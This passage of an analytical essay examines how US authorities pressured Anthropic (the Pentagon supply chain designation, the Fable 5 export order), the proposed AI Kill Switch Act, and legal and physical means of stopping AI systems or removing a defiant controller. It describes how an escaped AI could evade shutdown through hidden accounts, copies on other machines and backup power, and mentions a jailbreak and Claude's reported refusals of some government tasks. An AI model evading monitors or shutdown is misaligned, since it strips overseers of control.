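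The government wanted to change the terms on which Anthropic sold its models. It did not ask the company to dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, or anyone else. But a government could press cloud providers in the same way to enforce a dismissal, or to keep a controller in place because it preferred her to her lawful successor.

### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the relationship went well at first. The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military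 were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

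Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and shut it out of government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise government orders.

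*Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a note to clients by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), explained that the act could in theory have given the government Claude on the government's own terms. Amodei would have stayed in his post but lost part of his control over Claude, namely his say over what the military did with it. No court has decided whether the act can force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, since he was calling Claude both essential to national security and a danger to it.

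Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

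### How a ban on contractors could have reached the data centres

Hegseth's post did not mention cloud providers, and he may not have been thinking of them. But three days later, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, two major Pentagon contractors, hosted Anthropic's computing. If they could not do business with Anthropic, the company would lose the compute it ran on. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but this point does not depend on his sympathies.

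Anthropic would have struggled to find replacements. Microsoft and Oracle also had military contracts, and so did SpaceX, which began renting chips to Anthropic that May. Taken literally, Hegseth's words would have limited Anthropic to renting from companies that sold nothing to the American military, and few of those had hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

The ban was much weaker than the denial order against ZTE. A supplier that ignored Hegseth risked its Pentagon contracts, not its access to American goods, so the strength of his threat depended on what those contracts were worth to it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI alone could be worth more than ten times as much. Amazon and Google also had their stakes in Anthropic to protect.

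In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said publicly that Claude would remain available to their customers for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it allowed this. The companies' statements covered sales of Claude on their own platforms, not the machines they rented to Anthropic. But Amazon and Google also kept renting machines to Anthropic, and both were still among its providers when it added SpaceX as another.

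Some of Anthropic's customers were more cautious. More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Mortlock and colleagues warned contractors that Hegseth's ban appeared to exceed his powers but that he could still enforce it informally, perhaps by threatening to designate companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. A customer could avoid that risk by switching to another model, which would cost it far less than losing Anthropic would cost a cloud provider.

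### What the two procurement laws allow

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. He signed it on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day in two notices, each based on a different law. One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress first passed in 2010 to protect military systems from tampering. The other was section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

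| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate technology that an agency buys |
| Notice to the company | None required | 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Findings the agency must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
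| Review in court | Barred if the government restricts disclosure of its reasons, though constitutional claims may survive | By the federal appeals court in Washington, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Contracts it reaches | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology more generally |
| Contractors' private business | Not covered | Not covered |

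To use section 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, make the two findings in writing and tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Section 4713 requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer. The company then has its 30 days to respond before the agency head makes written findings and informs Congress.

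Under either law, the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and can tell a contractor not to use it in certain work for the department. For example, it can require Amazon to leave Claude out of a system Amazon builds for the Pentagon. But neither law lets the Pentagon stop Amazon from renting Anthropic machines to serve its other customers. Trump's order to all federal agencies also went beyond both laws. FASCSA allows a government-wide ban only if the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence issue their own orders after the company has had a chance to respond.

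The government had hardly used these powers before. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported case, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order covered only intelligence contracts. When the government wanted its contractors to stop using Huawei and ZTE equipment, Congress instead banned it by law, in the same defence act that left ZTE's settlement in place.

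### The case for treating Anthropic as a risk

The Pentagon cannot inspect an AI model as it would an aircraft part. Anthropic's training influences which requests Claude refuses, so an officer who relies on Claude may discover in the middle of an operation that it will not do a lawful task. Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to the appeals court's record as described in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), on the opinion site PJ Media.

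Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He called Claude a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company that might alter or disable it during a war. In later declarations he said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. There may be no time for such a call during a missile attack. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a recent military operation. Even if Anthropic had always meant well, the military would still depend on its continued goodwill. Hegseth thought that elected leaders, not technology executives, should make such decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein considered the designation unlawful, but they accepted that a vendor able to restrict uses during operations "creates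 a single point of failure".

Anthropic replied that it cannot interfere with a Claude model once the Pentagon or one of its contractors has installed it. The company cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask it. It cannot update the model remotely either, and has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence to the contrary.

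Anthropic also denied wanting a role in military decisions. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company had offered to state in the contract that it had no right "to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making", as *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael described. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

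This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic would sabotage Claude during a war. It is less reassuring about refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model beforehand, because no test can cover every request a soldier might make. The risk of such refusals would be a sensible reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but not for Amazon to stop renting Anthropic the machines it uses to serve civilian customers. The government did not try to defend that part of Hegseth's post in court.

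The government's conduct also makes it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. From April, several agencies discussed with Anthropic how to use Mythos, a new model the company was deploying to find weaknesses in software. Agencies that expected Anthropic to sabotage its models would probably not have wanted to use its most powerful one.

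### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. It challenged everything else, including both posts and the section 3252 designation, in a federal district court in California.

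On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the two posts and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She rejected as "Orwellian" the idea of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). But Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

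The FASCSA designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit, in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war, as the United States was then fighting Iran. The harm might have looked less contained if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's post, but Lin had already blocked it.

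On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not cover the designation, because that law concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had said that no milder measure would be enough, but the government's files contained no evidence that anyone had considered one.

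Lin also ruled on the ban that threatened Anthropic's compute. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban and asked her to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She refused, noting that he had never withdrawn it. She also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce such a ban quietly by declining to sign new contracts with companies that disobey.

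A week later, on 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). This was true of the FASCSA designation, which Lin had no power to review.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon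 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Since Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would refuse tasks the contract allowed.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic notice as harmless error. The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Lin had concluded the opposite from essentially the same events. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

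On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

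The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, at least for now. But according to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only after a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not give the Pentagon authority over whether Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic.

### The same pressure after a dismissal

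A council that had dismissed an AI director might want a government to make an announcement like Hegseth's. It would reach all her large providers at once, so the council wouldn't have to persuade each one. In the United States, though, neither procurement law would justify it. Congress would have to pass a new law, as it did against Huawei, or the president would have to find another power, such as the one he used to sanction the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which is easier to use against foreigners than against Americans.

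An unlawful announcement can still cut an AI developer off from its cloud providers if they obey before a court blocks it. In Anthropic's case, the court order took 27 days. Amazon and Google had good reasons not to obey, including their stakes in Anthropic and lawyers who could tell them that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. A smaller provider hoping for its first big defence contract might have closed Anthropic's account in the first week. Lin's injunction would not have required that provider to reopen the account, because it bound only the government.

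A government can also use this pressure against a lawful controller, as Hegseth did. Amodei was entitled to set the terms on which Anthropic sold Claude, and nobody with authority over him had said otherwise. In the council's case, a government that preferred the old director could threaten any provider that transferred the project's account to her successor. The provider might eventually win in court, but leaving the director in place would let it avoid months of litigation and lost contracts.

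A government that cut off a developer's compute might still be able to use the developer's models. The Pentagon's copies of Claude ran on its partners' systems, where Anthropic could not switch them off, so they could have kept working for a while even if Anthropic had lost its own data centres. The Pentagon would not have received new versions, and civilian customers who reached Claude through Anthropic would have lost access immediately. A shutdown would therefore harm a state with its own copy of a model less than the hospitals and firms that rely on the developer to run it.

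Anthropic could have ended the pressure just by signing a contract, which Amodei could have done without leaving his post. Its board could also have replaced him with someone willing to sign, but it did not. Hegseth's ban took none of Anthropic's models offline, though a separate order in June took Claude Fable 5 offline.

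## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, and what could follow if a developer refused

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about ten that evening, Anthropic had withdrawn both from all its customers, including Americans. Hegseth's ban in February could have hurt Anthropic only if its cloud providers had obeyed. The June order went to Anthropic itself, which disputed the grounds but complied within five hours. If Anthropic had refused, the government would have had to resort to fines, court orders and eventually sending officers to its premises.

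### Amazon's warning and the Commerce Department's letter

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They are versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations to defend their own systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking.

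Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around such safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after officials learned of Amazon's findings.

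Amazon's motives are harder to establish. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, and he may not have expected export controls. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's warning may only have settled an argument already under way.

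Officials first tried persuasion. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic obeyed it the same day. It carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

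Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model in any country. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

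### Disputed grounds and a negotiated return

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter contained no details of the security concern. As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which every other model Anthropic tried could do too. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

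Administration officials thought Anthropic was taking the release too lightly. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. That concern is about the model's general ability, so it would remain even if this jailbreak was trivial. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter against one technique, which fits Anthropic's description of a narrow flaw better than the idea that the model was too dangerous to release.

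The legal basis was doubtful as well. Mayer Brown (2026) lists two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to inform a particular exporter that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike an exported chip, however, Fable 5 stayed on American servers and sent back text. Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required interagency and public notice process.

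The two sides settled before any court could answer these questions. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them altogether, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. Its new filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms for programmers doing harmless work.

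Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks, devote staff and compute to joint research, and work towards a common standard for the industry. Nobody asked Amodei to resign, but the order stopped two models for a while and slightly weakened Anthropic's control, since officials would now see new models sooner.

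Anthropic's own engineers turned the models off. No one else touched a machine, and the weights stayed where they were. The company had strong reasons to cooperate, because it had just filed to sell shares to the public, its foreign staff and customers were locked out, and it called the order a misunderstanding it hoped to clear up soon. The director in the earlier example has already lost her post by a valid vote and would gain much less from complying.

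### What export law could do to a controller who ignored the letter

American export law punishes people as well as companies. Anyone who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to 20 years and be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The Commerce Department can also impose civil fines or issue a denial order like the one against ZTE. If each foreign user counted as a violation, a service with hundreds of millions of users would owe more in fines than it could pay within hours.

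But a licence requirement for foreigners does not forbid anyone to run a model. A director could probably comply with a letter like Lutnick's by locking out foreign users and keeping the system going with only a few American engineers. The letter would be useful to the council mainly if the director needed foreign revenue or staff to carry on.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argued in defence of his own bill that Washington had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" because it had no procedure for AI emergencies and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic had also called for a power to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

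### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It is not law. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) described it as stalled in September, although another member cosponsored it on 19 October, according to PolicyRisk. Senators blocked an attempt to fast-track one of the rival bills, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reported.

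The bill would cover AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company that runs such a system and offers it to others would have to comply if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules and could revise the definitions every year.

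In the U.S. House of Representatives' draft of 13 July, four kinds of incident outside testing would allow the secretary to issue an emergency order:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
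- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so he might suspend only one group of accounts. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and the system's records, and warn users. Officials would then check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site.

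A company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If he did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. That court could presumably suspend the order while it heard the case, though it refused to suspend Anthropic's supply chain designation.

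These triggers would probably not have justified the June order against Fable 5. Amazon's jailbreak killed nobody and caused no known damage, and the model did what its user asked. A government that wanted to withdraw a model because of what it might do would still have to use export controls or something similar.

The bill's triggers only partly cover a contested dismissal. A director who stays on after the council has dismissed her has not caused any of the listed incidents, as long as the system does what she intends. If the council also orders her to shut the system down and she refuses, the council could argue that she has interfered with a lawful instruction. The homeland security secretary would then decide whether the instruction was lawful, so an American official would in effect judge a dispute about an international treaty. The bill might also not apply to her project, because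 it exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use, and an international project may earn nothing.

Even a successful order would leave the director in charge. The bill contains no power to replace anyone, and the duty to preserve the weights falls on the company she runs. Preserving them would help a successor who later replaced her by other means, provided she had not sabotaged the files first.

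### A fine of $20 million a day

A company that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the maximum, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, or about 16% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in May 2026. That share would fall as the company's revenue grew.

Complying with the order could cost a developer more than the fine for refusing. Anthropic was taking in $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If the models it shut down brought in even a sixth of that, it would have lost more revenue than the fine would have cost. A controller who cared only about money might therefore pay the fine and keep the models running, at least until customers and lenders became alarmed. The fine would deter a controller even less if she thought she was protecting humanity from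 her successor.

The fine would also come late, because the secretary could impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The company would have to pay it, so in the council's case the project would pay for its dismissed director's defiance, leaving her successor with the debt.

The more serious threat is another clause, which lets the secretary ask the attorney general to sue in federal district court. A judge can then order a shutdown and punish anyone who disobeys, including the controller personally.

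### Six ways to stop a system, and why the last is weak

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published at the end of October, sets out six increasingly severe steps that American authorities could take to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The last column of the table applies each step to a human controller like the council's director.

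| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail against an escaped system | Against a dismissed director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | Her refusal is known, though her copying of the weights may not be |
| 2. Disconnect the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts nobody knows about | She controls the developer's accounts, so only the provider may help |
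| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | Her engineers would have to disobey her |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time | A landlord may cooperate, but a site the project owns answers to her |
| 5. Force network disconnection | Network carriers, exchanges and building operators | Authorities must reach every carrier, under untested or unsuitable laws | The system still runs for people inside the building |
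| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad | She can order more fuel |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to such a system fast enough. If private companies do not act on their own, the realistic route is a court order. Cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials may also struggle to find the right building, because a model can run at much smaller sites than the one where it was trained.

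Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building "could be trivially easy". Someone could pull the plug or block the internet connection. Vermeer is describing someone who is already in the right building and allowed to touch the switches, while the Brown paper is about officials who first have to find the building and get permission to enter or disconnect it.

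That permission seems to be missing more often than the technical means to stop a system. In a September paper, *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those incidents, the missing element was legal, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. The shares depend on how Perez classified the incidents, but they fit the Brown paper's criticism that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

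The Brown paper excludes people who misuse a system, because officials can order the system's owner to act. A director who defies such an order is much easier to deal with than an escaped program, because she has an address, a bank account and a passport. A court can fine her or bar her from the building, and police can arrest her. She also depends on engineers and suppliers who have careers to protect.

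But she has rights that a program lacks. She can hire lawyers, demand a hearing and appeal, and a judge must seriously consider that she may be right about the council. These procedures protect her against wrongful removal, and they also give her time to copy the weights.

### Emergency power orders keep data centres running

The federal government already intervenes in how data centres get electricity, but to keep the power on. In October 2026 the Energy Department feared power cuts across the mid-Atlantic states and issued an emergency order that lasted until 16 October. It told PJM, the region's grid operator, to direct data centres and other large customers to switch to backup generation if necessary, The National reported. The department estimated that the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

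A data centre that follows such an instruction disconnects from the grid and keeps computing. The order therefore shows that officials can take a data centre off the grid at short notice when its owner has working generators and no reason to object. It also confirms how much backup power a defiant controller could use.

The energy secretary's emergency powers would be difficult to use against a dismissed director. They come mainly from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress wrote to maintain the power supply. It lets the secretary order temporary connections and the generation and delivery of electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. A government lawyer might argue that it also covers disconnecting one dangerous customer, but a utility that acted on that argument could expect a lawsuit. Utilities normally disconnect customers for not paying their bills or for endangering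 the network, and she may be doing neither.

If the utility cut off her power anyway, the data centre might keep running on diesel. Many store enough for a day or more, and lorries can bring more. Police could stop the lorries but would have to blockade the site until the fuel ran out. She would notice the power cut at once and could use the remaining hours to send the weights elsewhere. Officials would do better to sever the network first, although they would then need every carrier to cooperate on the same day.

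### Warrants, contempt and receivership

Sending officers into the building avoids the problem of generators. American law allows this in several ways, some of which only let officers seize property, while others also let someone run the site afterwards.

A search warrant is the quickest option. A judge can issue one within hours, without telling the director, if there is probable cause to believe that officers will find evidence of a crime or property used in one. Staying in a post after dismissal is not in itself a crime, but logging in after the owner has withdrawn permission may be. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California upheld the conviction of David Nosal, a former recruiter whose associates had used a colleague's password to get into his old employer's database after the firm had revoked their access. Copying the weights could also be theft of trade secrets. A warrant lets officers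 collect evidence, but it does not authorise them to operate an AI system or hand it to a successor.

The council's project might even be immune from search. A 1945 law protects the property of an international organisation that the president has recognised, unless the organisation expressly waives its immunity. The council would have to waive it, but the director would probably claim that only she could.

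The project's lawful leaders could also go to a civil court. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let an owner ask a federal judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to order the seizure of property without warning to stop a trade secret from spreading. The owner must show, among other things, that the other side would probably ignore an ordinary court order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the court holds a hearing within seven days. Until then, nobody may connect a seized disk to a network unless both sides agree. This procedure suits stolen weights on a few disks, but a judge would hesitate to use it on a whole data centre, because the order must be as narrow as possible and must limit the harm to other people's businesses.

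The court first orders the director to leave, surrender her passwords and stop using the system. If she disobeys, it will usually hold her in contempt, and can fine her daily or jail her until she complies. A federal injunction also binds employees who know about it and help her, so an engineer who was willing to ignore the council might stop working for her once a marshal served him with the order. This may be the injunction's most useful effect, since she cannot run a large data centre alone.

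Jailing people does not always make them reveal a password. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent more than four years in jail for contempt because he did not unlock two encrypted hard drives. He said he had forgotten the passwords. In 2020 an appeals court ordered his release because the law limited his confinement to 18 months. American courts also disagree about when the constitutional right against self-incrimination allows a suspect to withhold a password.

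Receivership comes closest to an effective removal. A court appoints a receiver, who takes possession of a business or a building and runs it under the judge's supervision, much as the Amsterdam court's appointees run Nexperia. The receiver can pay staff, maintain the electricity contract and deal with customers. Loan agreements often give lenders the right to request a receiver, so a bank that financed a data centre may be able to get one more easily than the council could. But a receiver for the building controls only what its owner owned, and needs a separate order for any chips or weights that belong to another company.

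A takeover can be quick when the law and the staff are ready, as it was with First Republic Bank. On 1 May 2023 California's financial regulator closed the bank, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became its receiver, and JPMorgan Chase bought most of it. The bank's 84 branches opened that same day under the new owner. The FDIC had decades of practice, a statute for handling bank failures and a buyer lined up before the closure. Congress has set up nothing similar for AI developers, so a receiver would have no trained staff or rehearsed plan.

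### When a president sends troops or officials

A president might act without waiting for a judge. In April 1944 the retailer Montgomery Ward refused to follow a wartime labour board's order, and President Roosevelt had the government take over its Chicago premises. Soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government returned the business about two weeks later, and Avery went back to work. The army seized part of the company again that December, but he stayed in charge until 1955. His shareholders had not dismissed him, so there was no successor to take over.

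President Truman went further in 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The secretary asked the presidents of the seized companies to keep running the mills on the government's behalf, because nobody in his department knew how to make steel. In June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills without authorization from Congress.

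Later emergency laws do not fully fill the gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, so it might be easier to use against an international project than against an American company. A freeze stops the owner from dealing in the property, but the act does not let the government take ownership in peacetime. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, has no provision on who should lead a company. A president might still send officers into a data centre on his own authority before any court could stop him. He would then control the building, and the council would have to persuade him to hand it over.

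### Inside the building

Even if the staff let officers with valid papers arrest the director while the machines were running, the officers would first need working credentials to hand control to a successor. A well-run data centre encrypts its disks, and the keys stay in the machines' memory only while the power is on. If somebody has already cut the electricity, or a loyal engineer shuts the racks down as the police come in, the weights may survive as files that nobody can open. FBI agents faced the same difficulty in 2013 with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road. They waited until he had logged in to his laptop in a San Francisco library, and one of them grabbed it before he could close it. This would be harder in a data centre, which has thousands of machines and probably several people able to lock them. A supplier that could disable the chips remotely could stop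 the system without a raid, but this would not open the files.

To keep a large model running, the successor also needs engineers who understand how its software spreads work across thousands of chips. Replacements from another developer might need weeks or months to learn this. A court can order the director's engineers to stop helping her, but it will not order them to work for somebody else, because American judges do not force people to perform personal services. The successor has to persuade them with pay, legal protection and a convincing account of why the council dismissed the director.

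Finally, the officers cannot be sure that they have the only copy. They can examine outgoing traffic records and question the engineers under oath, but a director who expected the raid could have altered the records or carried the weights out on a few disks weeks earlier. The successor would therefore have to plan for a rival copy. She might keep the seized system disconnected from the network and search for copies, or run it at once so that the director has no advantage.

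## Locks built into chips: operating licences, location checks and remote disabling

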